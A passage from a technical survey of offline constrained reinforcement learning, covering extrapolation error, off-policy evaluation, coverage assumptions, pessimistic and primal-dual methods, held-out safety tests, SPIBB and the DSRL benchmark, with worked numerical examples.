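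*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le et al., 2019) compared 33 methods in eight environments and found no consistent winner. FQE came within 10% of the best method in 23.7% of the tests, importance weighting with both refinements in 4.7%, and a hybrid of FQE and importance weighting in 30%. Every method was less accurate when episodes were long or the two policies differed greatly. Three of the paper's four authors had also introduced FQE, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence for it.

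### An action missing from the data

Suppose the dataset contains thousands of fast and slow decisions but no examples of a third available action, "shortcut". A neural network still predicts a reward and a cost for it, say 1.2 and 0.1, while the true cost is 1. The table shows the estimated penalised return of each action, r − λc.

| λ | Fast | Slow | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
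| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | −4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 12 | −11 | 0 | 0 |

A primal-dual learner that starts with λ = 0 picks the shortcut. The shortcut's estimated cost is 0.1, below the limit of 0.3, so λ stays at zero and training appears to have succeeded. The true cost exceeds the limit by 0.7, but the data contain no evidence of this. An online learner would observe the true cost the first time it took the shortcut.

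The usual precautions don't help, because they all use the same wrong cost estimate. If λ starts at 5, the learner still picks the shortcut, and λ then falls to zero. PID control receives the same estimated cost of 0.1. Tightening the limit from 0.3 to 0.2 changes nothing, because the estimate is still below the limit. In tests reported in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some offline methods even incurred higher costs under stricter limits.

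Importance weighting can't detect the problem either. If a policy always takes the shortcut, every recorded decision has a weight of zero, so the policy's estimated cost is zero.

Li and colleagues prove that more data of the same kind doesn't help. For example, two environments might differ only in the cost of a shortcut, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. If the behaviour policy never takes the shortcut, both environments produce the same data, so any method gives the same estimate of that cost in both. The estimate must be wrong by 0.5 or more in at least one of them, however large the dataset.

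They state this result for rewards, but the argument applies equally to costs. It also covers rare actions. An action that the behaviour policy takes once in 1,000 decisions is missing from 37% of datasets with 1,000 decisions. The regression method that Li and colleagues study assigns a value of zero to missing actions. When values can't be negative, zero is the most cautious guess for a reward but the most optimistic one for a cost.

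### Why training seeks out the errors

The learner chooses the action with the highest estimated r − λc, which favours actions with overestimated rewards and underestimated costs. It therefore favours errors like the one in the shortcut's cost, even if the network is just as likely to overestimate a cost as to underestimate it. Suppose ten actions missing from the dataset each have a true cost of 0.5, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest of the ten estimates is then about 0.19 on average.

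In longer problems, these errors also spread to earlier steps. *SMAC* (2026) describes how an overestimate for a missing action enters the previous step's training target, which raises that step's value and makes the policy favour the missing action even more. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes errors that accumulate and drive the policy towards actions missing from the data.

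Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error and attribute it to three related causes. The data may lack an action, contain too few examples to show where an action leads, or come mostly from states the new policy rarely visits, so that training gives too little weight to the states it does visit.

They tested DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, without letting it interact with the robot. There were three datasets:

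- all the experience of another DDPG agent that trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions,
- the growing experience of an agent that trained at the same time, using the same algorithm and data, and
- a million steps from a trained expert.

The offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three cases. In the second case, both agents learned from the same data, yet the gap in performance was large in every trial. With the expert's data, the offline agent soon moved away from the expert's actions, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

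Fujimoto and colleagues explain that when an online agent overestimates an action, it tries that action, and the new data correct the estimate. Extrapolation error can even help by encouraging exploration. An agent trained on a fixed dataset can't collect the data that would correct its estimate. These experiments involve only rewards, but a cost critic learns from the same kind of targets and has the same weakness.

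### A two-player game on recorded data

Le and colleagues developed FQE as part of a primal-dual method for learning from a fixed dataset under one or more constraints. Their method minimises a main cost, but the version here maximises a reward to match the earlier notation.

They use the earlier picture of the Lagrangian as a game between a policy player and an opponent, whose multipliers may add up to at most B. Each round has five steps:

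1. Train a policy on r − λc using fitted Q iteration. This works like FQE, except that the target uses the best available action in the next state instead of the policy's own action.
2. Estimate the policy's reward return and cost returns with FQE.
3. Average these estimates over all rounds so far. This gives the estimated returns of the mixture policy. Average the multipliers too.
4. Test whether either player could still gain much by changing strategy. If not, stop and return the mixture.
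5. Otherwise, shift weight towards the constraints that the latest policy exceeds, and away from those it satisfies.

The last step uses exponentiated gradient, an update that multiplies each weight by an exponential function of the excess and then rescales the weights. A dummy constraint that every policy satisfies takes up the unused part of the budget B.

The algorithm stops when two Lagrangian values differ by at most a threshold ω. The lower value is the mixture's Lagrangian under the multipliers that are worst for it. To get the upper value, the algorithm trains another policy against the average multipliers and estimates that policy's Lagrangian.

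In the fast/slow example with B = 4, suppose four of the first ten policies went fast and the average multiplier is 0.95. The mixture has a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0.4. The cost is 0.1 over the limit, so the worst multiplier is 4 and the lower value is 0.4 − 4 × 0.1 = 0. The best policy against a multiplier of 0.95 is to go fast, which gives an upper value of 1 − 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.335. The gap of 0.335 is large, so training continues. With 30% fast policies and an average multiplier of 1, both values are 0.3 and the algorithm stops.

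The shortcut passes this test because the test uses only estimated returns to check whether the two players have settled. A mixture of policies that all take the shortcut has an estimated reward of 1.2 and no estimated violation, so the lower value is 1.2. The upper value is 1.2 plus 0.2 times the average multiplier, so the gap between the two values shrinks as the multiplier falls. The algorithm therefore stops and returns a policy whose true cost is more than three times the limit.

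The method also needs a lot of computation. With two constraints, each round trains two policies and runs FQE six times. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object to this amount of computation and warn that evaluation errors can build up from round to round. Their practical algorithm drops off-policy evaluation. It chooses among a few fixed multiplier values with a bandit algorithm, which learns from repeated trials which option works best.

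### What Theorem 4.4 promises

Le and colleagues prove a bound on the true reward and cost of the returned mixture π̂. Let R and G be the largest possible reward and cost returns, V = R + BG, ε the error allowed in each regression, and K the number of regression rounds. The coefficient β measures how well the data cover what other policies would do. With high probability,

J(π̂) ≥ J* − ω − (4 + B)γ/(1 − γ)³ × (√β ε + 2γ^(K/2) V)

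and, for each constraint,

J_C(π̂) ≤ d + 2(V + ω)/B + √γ/(1 − γ)^(3/2) × (√β ε + 2γ^(K/2) V/√(1 − γ))

The number of recorded steps must be proportional to V⁴/ε², apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the complexity of the functions used.

The threshold ω appears because the algorithm stops before the game has fully converged. The terms with γ^(K/2) come from the arbitrary starting function and shrink as K grows. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1,000, γ^(K/2) is below 0.007. The powers of 1 − γ arise because small errors accumulate over many steps. In the reward bound, B multiplies the error because the learner multiplies its cost estimates by λ, which can be as large as B.

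The term 2(V + ω)/B is meant to show that a higher cap on the multipliers gives better control of the cost. As printed, it doesn't show this, because V = R + BG makes 2V/B equal to 2R/B + 2G, which never falls below 2G. No policy can cost more than G, so the bound would be useless.

The appendix proves a tighter bound. If the mixture exceeds a limit by x, the opponent can impose a penalty of Bx. The mixture can offset this only by earning more reward than a feasible policy, and two reward returns differ by at most 2R. The estimated excess is therefore at most 2(R + ω)/B, which does vanish as B grows. The theorem needlessly replaces R with the larger V, and keeping R would give the result Le and colleagues intended.

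Raising B still increases the amount of data the theorem requires, because that amount grows with V. When BG is much larger than R, doubling B multiplies the requirement by nearly 16.

The requirement is enormous even for moderate values. With γ = 0.99, R = G = 100, B = 10 and β = 100, keeping the regression part of the cost error below 1 requires an ε of about 0.0001, which makes V⁴/ε² about 10²⁰. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but it can't certify a policy trained on a dataset of realistic size.

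The proof also treats each round's regression targets as fixed in advance, although the algorithm computes them from functions fitted to the same data. Evaluating a policy on the data that trained it tends to favour policies whose estimates are too optimistic, and a separate test set would reduce this bias.

### The coefficient nobody can check

The coefficient β compares where policies could go with what the data contain. For each number of steps m, take the probability that an agent is in state s and chooses action a after m steps, and divide it by the share of the data with that state and action. The largest such ratio, over all states, actions and policies, is β(m). The agent may even switch policies at every step. The concentration coefficient is a weighted average of these ratios:

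β = (1 − γ)² × [β(1) + 2γβ(2) + 3γ²β(3) + …]

In fast/slow, if one recorded decision in ten was fast, a policy that always goes fast has a ratio of 10. For the shortcut, the ratio is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, β is finite only if the behaviour policy has some chance of producing every state and action that any policy could reach. Le and colleagues write that β is finite in all such problems, but their appendix defines it as infinite when this condition fails.

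This requirement is called full coverage. It applies even to reckless policies that the learner would never return, because the proof must rule out errors for every policy that training might consider. A dataset from careful drivers violates it because the data doesn't cover reckless driving.

Many examples of every action aren't enough either. Le and colleagues describe a "combination lock", a row of states in which "right" moves the agent one state forward and "left" sends it back to the start. Suppose there are 30 states and the only cost is in the last one. A random behaviour policy has about a 1 in 540 million chance of making the 29 consecutive moves to the right needed to get there. A dataset of ten million steps would contain each action about five million times but almost certainly no visit to the last state, which a policy that always moves right would reach in 29 steps.

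Nobody can calculate β from the dataset, because β depends on which states untried policies would reach, and the dataset may contain no data from those states. A user can assume full coverage or design the data collection to provide it, but can't verify it afterwards.

The theorem also assumes Bellman completeness. Whenever the learner computes regression targets from one of its functions, another of its functions must represent their expected values exactly. Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this a strong assumption and point out that adding functions can break it, so a larger network won't necessarily help. They also cite a proof that some further assumption is necessary even with good coverage and functions that can represent the true values of every policy.

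### A frozen lake and a racing car

Le and colleagues tested their method on two simulated tasks. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid to a goal, and falling into a hole ends the episode. They collected 5,000 episodes and limited the probability of falling to 0.1, about 75% of its value under the behaviour policy.

The gap between the two values in the stopping test shrank quickly. The learned policy stayed within the limit throughout, and its main objective approached the best value an online agent achieved without a constraint. It also did better than the behaviour policy on both measures.

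This is an easy test for an offline method. The behaviour policy chose a random action 95% of the time, so each of the four actions had a probability of at least 0.24 in every state it visited. The limit also hardly conflicts with reaching the goal, because an agent that falls into a hole can't reach the goal. The learned policy did about as well on the main objective as an agent trained with no limit, which suggests that the limit reduced its performance little or not at all.

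In CarRacing, a harder task, the agent sees the track as a colour image and chooses among 12 combinations of steering, accelerating and braking. The dataset had about 94,000 steps from roughly 1,500 episodes, collected by running random variations of an agent trained online. One constraint limited braking, as a measure of smooth driving, and the other limited the distance from the centre of the lane. Both limits were 75% of the online agent's values.

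The learned mixture exceeded the braking limit for the first several rounds and then met both limits. It performed comparably to the unconstrained online agent on the main objective. Le and colleagues also tried a grid of fixed penalties with fitted Q iteration and with an older method, least-squares policy iteration. About 10% of all the resulting policies met both limits, and none of those came from the older method. This supports adjusting the multipliers during training, at least when the data contain varied behaviour.

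FQE was much more accurate on this task than importance weighting or doubly robust methods. Importance weighting usually gave an estimate of zero, because the policy was deterministic and recorded episodes lasted up to 469 steps. An estimated constraint cost of zero makes any policy appear to meet the limit.

Le and colleagues ran their policies in the simulator to confirm that they met the limits, but someone with only the dataset would have had to rely on FQE's estimates. Le and colleagues also suggest that users who want a single policy instead of a mixture choose the one with the best FQE estimates, but this again favours policies whose costs FQE has underestimated.

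## What can be guaranteed from a fixed dataset

The theorem of Le and colleagues applies only if the dataset covers every policy that training might consider, including unsafe ones. Researchers have tried two ways to avoid this requirement. One is to make the learner pessimistic about actions it has little data on, so that the data need to cover only one good policy. The other is to train the new policy by any method and accept it only if it passes a statistical test on episodes held out from training.

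### How pessimism lowers the demand on the data

A pessimistic learner rates each policy by the lowest reward and the highest cost consistent with the data. In the earlier example, a neural network predicted a cost of 0.1 for the shortcut, an action missing from the data. If rewards and costs are known only to lie between 0 and 1, a pessimistic learner assigns the shortcut a reward of 0 and a cost of 1. The shortcut's penalised return is then −λ, which is never higher than the 0 for going slow, so the learner gains nothing by choosing it.

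The general argument takes three steps. Fix λ, and let Ĵ be a pessimistic estimate of the penalised return J_λ, one that with high probability is too low for every policy. If π̂ is the policy with the highest estimate and π* is the policy we want to match, then

J_λ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) = J_λ(π*) − error(π*)

The first inequality holds because the estimates are too low, and the second because the learner selected π̂. Only the error for π* appears, so the estimates for all other policies can be far too low without weakening the bound. Without pessimism, the bound would also contain the error for π̂, which could be any policy.

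The data therefore need to cover only π*. The usual measure is C*, the largest ratio between how often π* takes an action in a state and how often that state-action pair appears in the data. If one recorded decision in ten was fast, the best policy (p = 0.3) has a ratio of 3 for fast and 0.78 for slow, so C* = 3. Full coverage would also have to include the shortcut, whose ratio is infinite. Some authors instead use the root mean square of the ratios over the data, which is only 1.2 for the best policy.

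### Why the multiplier brings full coverage back

This argument holds for a fixed λ, but a primal-dual method also has to choose λ. Hong and colleagues combine the two in their primal-dual-critic algorithm, PDCA. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit a pessimistic reward critic and a pessimistic cost critic to the current policy.
2. Estimate the policy's cost return separately, by off-policy evaluation.
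3. Set λ to its cap B if that estimate exceeds the limit, and to zero otherwise.
4. Shift the policy towards actions with a higher penalised value, for example by a natural policy gradient step.

The algorithm returns the mixture of the policies from all rounds. Its critics must approximately satisfy the Bellman equation on the recorded steps, under many different weightings of those steps. Among functions that do, training favors a reward critic that gives the policy's actions lower values than the recorded actions, and a cost critic that gives them higher costs. No recorded step contains the shortcut, so the data don't rule out the most pessimistic estimates of its reward and cost.

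Step 2 is difficult because setting λ requires determining whether the current policy is over the limit, which a pessimistic estimate can't do. If the estimate is too low, λ is zero and the policy can stay over the limit. If it is too high, λ is at its cap even though the policy is feasible, and the bound on reward weakens by B times the unused margin. The estimate must be accurate for every policy encountered during training, so Hong and colleagues assume that the data cover every policy in the class. They leave the weaker assumption to future work.

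Their theorem still improves on the one by Le and colleagues. It drops Bellman completeness, and assumes instead that the learner's functions can represent the true values of every policy and that its weightings include the one that turns the data into the best policy's visits. Strict feasibility must also hold, with a known margin that is a fraction m of the largest possible cost return. The mixture's reward and cost are then within about ε of the optimum and the limit if the number of recorded steps is proportional to

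C² / ((1 − γ)⁴m²ε²)

apart from a logarithmic term for the size of the function classes. C is the root-mean-square coverage of the worst-covered policy. Training with a slightly stricter limit makes the mixture exactly feasible for the same order of data. With γ = 0.99, m = 0.1 and ε = 1, the expression is 10¹⁰ even with perfect coverage. The corresponding formula for Le and colleagues has 1 − γ to the tenth power.

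Chemingui and colleagues prove a similar result for a method that repeatedly runs any offline algorithm on the reward r − λc and adjusts λ. The error of the average policy is the offline algorithm's error plus a term that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. They argue that the same error rate can be used for every λ, because coverage coefficients depend little on the reward. This is true of full coverage, but the best policy changes with λ, and so does its coverage. In the fast/slow example, the best policy at λ = 0 is to always go fast, and its coverage ratio is 10 instead of 3.

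### A fixed penalty on the excess

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, get rid of the multiplier update. Their method, WSAC, uses a constant λ but charges it only on cost above a threshold. In fast/slow with λ = 2, the learner would maximise

p − 2 × max(0, p − 0.3)

This rises until p = 0.3 and falls afterwards, so its maximum is at the correct policy. The usual penalty λp can't achieve this for any λ. A penalty on the excess works for every λ above the optimal multiplier, because each unit of cost over the limit then adds more penalty than reward.

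An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can't optimise the excess because it is not a sum of costs per step, so WSAC approximates it state by state. The user supplies a reference policy, and WSAC penalises the actor with weight λ wherever the pessimistic cost critic's estimate for an action is higher than its average for the reference policy in that state.

Theorem 5.2 compares the result with the reference policy. With returns scaled to averages per step, the learned mixture has

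- a reward at most ε_stat below the reference policy's, and
- a cost at most ε_stat + 1/((1 − γ)λ) above it,

apart from constants and the errors of the function classes and the optimiser. The statistical error ε_stat shrinks as 1/√N with N recorded steps, and grows with the coverage coefficient of the reference policy alone. With γ = 0.99, bringing the last term down to 0.01 takes a λ of 10,000.

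The theorem needs neither strict feasibility nor Bellman completeness, but the critics must still be able to represent the values of every policy. If the reference is the behaviour policy, coverage is perfect by definition, and the theorem guarantees that the learned policy does no worse than the people or programs that produced the data. But if they exceeded the limit, the learned policy may too. Using the best feasible policy as the reference would give a near-optimal result, but the user would need to have that policy already, which would make the algorithm unnecessary.

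The algorithm as printed is also flawed because it applies the penalty to each action separately. Suppose the reference policy goes fast with probability 0.3. Going fast has a cost 0.7 above the reference average, so with λ = 2 it scores 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, while going slow scores 0. The actor therefore always goes slow and earns less than the reference policy, which contradicts the theorem. The argument does hold if the reference policy is deterministic, or if the penalty applies to the actor's average cost in each state.

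### Learning weights instead of evaluating policies

Wei and colleagues conjecture that primal-dual methods need data that covers every policy, citing a proof that a fixed dataset covering only a single policy is not enough to solve two-player games. Their reasoning applies to methods like PDCA, which evaluate each intermediate policy, but other primal-dual methods, including one Wei co-wrote, avoid that step.

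*Safe and Efficient*, by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, presents that method, which starts from the linear programme over visit frequencies. It writes each frequency as a weight w(s, a) times that state-action pair's share of the data. The reward and the cost are then weighted averages over recorded steps, and the learner chooses the weights directly. In the fast/slow example, if one recorded decision in ten is fast, the solution is w = 3 for fast and 0.78 for slow. The weight on the shortcut has no effect because the data contain no shortcut steps. The algorithm updates the multiplier using the weighted average of recorded costs, so it never has to evaluate an unsupported policy.

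The algorithm averages the weights over all its iterations and converts the average into a single policy, so the user doesn't have to deploy a mixture of policies. This policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the action's weight times its probability under the behaviour policy. If the user doesn't know the behaviour policy's probabilities, they can estimate them by counting actions in the data. In a state where all the weights are zero, the policy picks an action at random, which is a poor default for safety.

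Zhang and colleagues assume that the data cover the best policy, that the learner's functions include that policy's weights, and that a second class of functions can detect any inconsistency in the visit frequencies. Their Theorem 1 bounds how far the cost can exceed the limit, and the bound shrinks as 1/((1 − γ)√n), but a violation is still possible. The method loosens the limit slightly during training because sampling error might otherwise exclude the best policy. Loosening the limit is the opposite of pessimism about cost, and the method's safety comes from keeping to recorded actions.

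The constants are explicit, so we can calculate how much data is needed. With γ = 0.99, weights of at most 3, a million combinations of functions and 95% confidence, keeping the average cost per step within 0.03 of the limit takes about 140 billion recorded steps, even with unlimited computation.

Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, object to the conversion from weights to a policy. Practical methods usually do it by imitating the recorded actions in proportion to their weights. They construct a problem with two states and two actions where this imitation, done on a finite sample, picks the wrong policy with a probability that doesn't shrink as the sample grows, although the weights themselves are good. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, therefore learns the policy alongside the weights. It looks for a saddle point of

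(1 − γ)Q(s₀, π) + average of w(s, a)[r − λc + γQ(s′, π) − Q(s, a)] + λ(1 − γ)d

where s₀ is the starting state and the average is over recorded steps. The weights and the policy try to raise this quantity, and Q and λ try to lower it. If the weights match the policy's visits, all the terms in Q cancel and what remains is the Lagrangian times 1 − γ. If they don't match, a suitable Q can exploit the difference.

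This only works if the learner's class of functions contains such a Q. Ko and colleagues show that the game can otherwise produce a suboptimal policy, even when the class contains the optimal value function for every λ. To rule this out, they assume that the class contains every policy's value functions and certain combinations of them. If the problem is also strictly feasible and the data cover the best policy, the returned mixture is within about C*/√n of both the optimum and the limit.

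Stronger assumptions about the environment make the task easier. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, so the value of every policy is linear too. The error again shrinks as 1/√n if the data cover one policy. For problems small enough to store in a table, Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) give a lower bound on how much data offline constrained learning needs, in terms of how well the data cover a single policy.

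| Method | What the data must cover | What the user must supply | Guarantee on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDCA | Every policy in the class | Margin of strict feasibility | Close to the limit, or below it after tightening |
| WSAC | The reference policy | Reference policy | Close to the reference policy's cost |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | The best policy | Behaviour policy, or an estimate of it | Close to the limit |
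| PDOCRL | The best policy | Margin of strict feasibility and a bound on C* | Close to the limit |

### What stays unverifiable

Requiring the dataset to cover one good policy is far more reasonable than requiring it to cover every reckless one, but a user still can't check this coverage, because C* depends on where the best policy goes and nobody knows that policy in advance. PDOCRL needs an upper bound on C* as an input. In the fast/slow example, if the user guesses 2 when the true value is 3, the weight on fast can't exceed 2, and the learner can't go above p = 0.2. In this case the mistake only loses reward. Guessing too high increases the statistical error.

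No one can confirm that a neural network represents the values of every policy. All four theorems also treat the recorded steps as independent draws, but in real datasets each step in an episode depends on the one before. Most of the bounds also leave their constants unspecified. A user who has trained a policy with one of these methods therefore has good reasons to expect a moderate cost, but can't get a number for that particular policy's cost from the theorems.

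### A test on episodes the learner has not seen

The Seldonian framework, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from that missing number. The user defines the behaviour to avoid and a tolerated failure probability δ, and the algorithm must keep the probability of returning a policy with that behaviour at or below δ. It may also return no policy. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, apply the framework to offline reinforcement learning with several rewards. For a cost limit, the simplest version works like this:

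1. Split the recorded episodes into a training set and a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose one candidate policy, by any method.
3. Estimate the candidate's cost return on the test set, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. If the total is at or below the limit, return the candidate. Otherwise return the behaviour policy, or nothing.

If the learner in step 2 is biased, badly tuned or stuck in a local optimum, it will produce candidates that fail, but the guarantee still holds.

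Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that is valid for any distribution of costs. If each of n independent episodes contributes a number between 0 and R, the margin is

R√(log(1/δ) / (2n))

With 1,000 episodes, costs between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the margin for estimation error is 0.039. A policy therefore passes a limit of 0.3 only if its estimated cost is at most 0.261.

That calculation assumes the costs were observed under the candidate policy. The test episodes come from the behaviour policy, so the evaluator has to reweight them, and R becomes the largest possible weighted cost. If weighted costs can reach 10, the margin is 0.39, and no policy can pass, even with an estimated cost of zero. Getting the margin back to 0.039 would take 100,000 episodes.

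In the fast/slow example, suppose the behaviour policy goes fast one time in ten. A candidate that goes fast with probability p gives each recorded fast decision a weight of 10p, so the margin is 0.39p. If the estimate is exactly right, the candidate passes when 1.39p ≤ 0.3, or p ≤ 0.216. At p = 0.216, the candidate earns more than twice the reward of the behaviour policy, but over a quarter less than the limit would allow. Longer episodes are much harder because the weights multiply, so three decisions with a weight of 3 each give a factor of 27.

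A policy that always takes the shortcut also passes, because importance weighting estimates its cost as zero. If the evaluator knows the behaviour policy, they can reject candidates that take actions that policy never takes. The evaluator can instead estimate safety, 1 − c, and require it to be at least 0.7. Actions missing from the data then count as completely unsafe, so the shortcut scores 0 and fails. This version is also less strict in fast/slow, where it puts weight on the plentiful slow decisions and so accepts candidates up to about p = 0.27.

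The guarantee also depends on testing only one candidate. A user who tries 20 policies on the same episodes and keeps any that pass has 20 chances to accept one wrongly. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the margin must rise from 0.039 to 0.055. Satija and colleagues write the test as a constraint inside the search for a policy, which makes this kind of reuse likely. In their experiments, they also replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Student's t-test. Its margins are narrower, but they are exact only for normally distributed estimates, and importance-weighted costs are often extremely skewed.

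### Staying close to the behaviour policy

Satija and colleagues' main method doesn't use a held-out test. It extends safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, which Laroche and colleagues introduced in 2019. SPIBB changes the behaviour policy only for state-action pairs with more than a set number of samples, and copies it everywhere else. A softer version gives each state a budget ε and requires

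Σ_a e(s, a) |π(a|s) − b(a|s)| ≤ ε

where b is the behaviour policy and e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks as the pair appears more often. Suppose the error bounds are 0.1 for fast, 0.05 for slow and 2 for the shortcut, and the budget is 0.03. The learner can then move up to 0.2 of the probability from slow to fast, but only 0.015 from slow to the shortcut.

With several objectives, the new policy must also be at least as good as the behaviour policy on each of them, in every state, according to a model estimated from the data. Within these constraints, it maximises a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights that the user chooses. The behaviour policy satisfies these constraints, so the problem always has a solution.

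Proposition 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value on each objective is at most εv_max/(1 − γ) below the behaviour policy's, where v_max is the largest possible value. The experiments used γ = 0.99 and budgets ε of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Even the smallest budget allows a loss of v_max, so the proposition guarantees almost nothing at the tested settings. As with CPO, the evidence that the method works in practice comes from experiments.

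The method can also enforce a fixed limit on cost. The data directly give the behaviour policy's cost. Adding the estimated change in cost and the error terms to this gives an upper bound on the new policy's cost. If that bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

Satija and colleagues tested both approaches on 100 random grid worlds with a goal and some pits, setting δ to 0.1. A run failed if the new policy was worse than the behaviour policy on either objective. A learner that only maximised the weighted sum failed often, however much data it had. The held-out test and SPIBB with a tuned budget both kept failures below 10%, even with ten episodes, and SPIBB improved more on the behaviour policy from the same data.

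They also used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. One reward measured survival, and a second penalised treatments that clinicians rarely gave. The table shows the estimated returns when the user put all the weight on survival.

| Policy | Survival return (higher is better) | Rare-treatment penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Unconstrained | 97.68 | 27.64 |
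| SPIBB | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| Held-out test | 65.95 | 13.37 |

The unconstrained policy seems to save far more patients, but it relies on treatments with little data, where its survival estimate is least trustworthy. The held-out test gave exactly the same figures when the weights ignored both objectives, with no variation between runs, so it had probably rejected every alternative and returned the clinicians' own policy. With equal weight on both objectives, the SPIBB policy had an estimated survival return of 86.77 and a penalty of 2.53, both better than the clinicians'. All these figures are off-policy estimates, and Satija and colleagues warn against reading them as evidence that the policies are ready for patients.

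### What each side gives up

Satija and colleagues make three criticisms that apply to Lagrangian methods, although they don't name those methods. First, they argue that nobody can estimate the coverage constant in Le and colleagues' theorem in practice. Second, constrained formulations require the user to know the right limit in advance, whereas the behaviour policy's own performance provides a limit that can be obtained from the data. Third, a weighted sum of rewards can improve while one of its parts gets worse. A multiplier is meant to prevent this by adjusting the weights, but offline those adjustments depend on the same doubtful estimates.

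The newer theory only partly addresses the first criticism. Ko and colleagues replace a constant that applies to all policies with one that applies to a single policy, but the user still has to guess it. In return, their theorem guarantees a policy close to the best feasible one. Satija and colleagues make no claim about optimality, and doubt that anyone can make one offline without unrealistic assumptions.

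The held-out test also assumes that the episodes are independent, that the deployed policy faces the same environment, and that the evaluator knows the behaviour policy's action probabilities. Its confidence level limits how often an unsafe policy passes, but doesn't give the probability that a policy that passed is safe. If a learner proposes only unsafe policies, 5% of them may still pass.

The choice between testing a policy and learning one pessimistically depends largely on the fallback. A hospital that can continue its current practice loses little when a test rejects the new policy. If the behaviour policy breaks the limit, however, returning to it is unsafe, and pessimistic learning may be the only way to get a better policy. A user can also easily combine the two by training the candidate pessimistically and then testing it. This leaves less data for training, and the test may still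 reject every candidate when episodes are long.

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, build confidence levels into training. Each update takes the step closest to the direction of steepest improvement that keeps the predicted cost within the limit, leaving a margin that grows with the length of the step. They calculate how many episodes are enough for an update to keep a safe policy safe with any chosen probability, and the episodes may come from other policies. The probability applies to each update separately, so 100 updates at 99.9% each guarantee only about a 90% chance that every policy along the way is safe. The method can start from recorded data but is not purely offline, because when an update needs more episodes than the dataset contains, the user has to collect more or stop training.

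## How offline methods perform in experiments

The theorems for fixed datasets depend on conditions that nobody can check, so researchers who train neural networks offline mostly compare their methods by experiment. Nearly all the comparisons below use the same collection of datasets.

### The DSRL benchmark

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, a set of recorded episodes for 38 simulated tasks. Twenty-one come from Safety-Gymnasium and eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym, where a ball, car, drone or ant moves along a corridor or around a circle. The other nine come from MetaDrive, a driving simulator with three levels of road difficulty and three of traffic.

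The data comes from agents trained online with several safe algorithms, including CPO, FOCOPS and PID multipliers, under a range of cost limits. Episodes with nearly the same reward and cost were then thinned out, which left over 75,000 episodes. Because part of this data comes from agents trained to meet a cost limit, many real-world records would be harder to learn from.

Each policy gets two scores:

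- Normalised reward is (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min), where R is the policy's average total reward, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest totals recorded for the task.
- Normalised cost is the policy's average total cost divided by the limit. A policy with a score above 1 counts as unsafe, whatever its reward.

In the original protocol, every method trains with three different limits and three random seeds, and each policy runs for 20 episodes. The limits are 10, 20 and 40 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium, according to *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The published score is the average over all these runs, which can hide violations. A method that always has a cost of 15 scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 under limits of 10, 20 and 40. Its average of 0.875 is below 1, so it counts as safe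 even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

### How the earlier methods work

The most direct approach adds a multiplier λ to an existing offline learner. BCQ, which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed to reduce extrapolation error, trains a model to generate actions like those in the data and picks among them. BEAR also keeps the policy's actions within the range of the data. BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian add a cost critic to these learners and update λ by the PID rule, using the critic's estimate in place of a measured cost.

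Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such simple combinations learn only suboptimal policies. Their method, CPQ, trains the cost critic to assign high costs to actions unlike those in the data, and trains the reward critic only on actions whose estimated cost is acceptable. In the earlier example, this would raise the estimated cost of the unrecorded shortcut from 0.1 to above the limit and rule it out. However, training a network to raise its cost estimates for unfamiliar actions may also raise its estimates for familiar ones.

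COptiDICE (Lee et al., 2022) instead learns a weight for each recorded step, so that the weighted data match the visit frequencies of a better policy. It penalises weights that depart far from the original data. To allow for sampling error, it limits the highest cost estimate it could get by slightly reweighting the dataset. It enforces this limit with a multiplier, then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to their weights.

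The constrained decision transformer (CDT) treats control as sequence prediction. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, takes as input the last few states and actions and two targets, the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed. It learns to predict the recorded agent's next action. The user sets both targets at deployment, so the same trained network can be used with many cost limits. After each step, the program subtracts that step's reward and cost from the targets.

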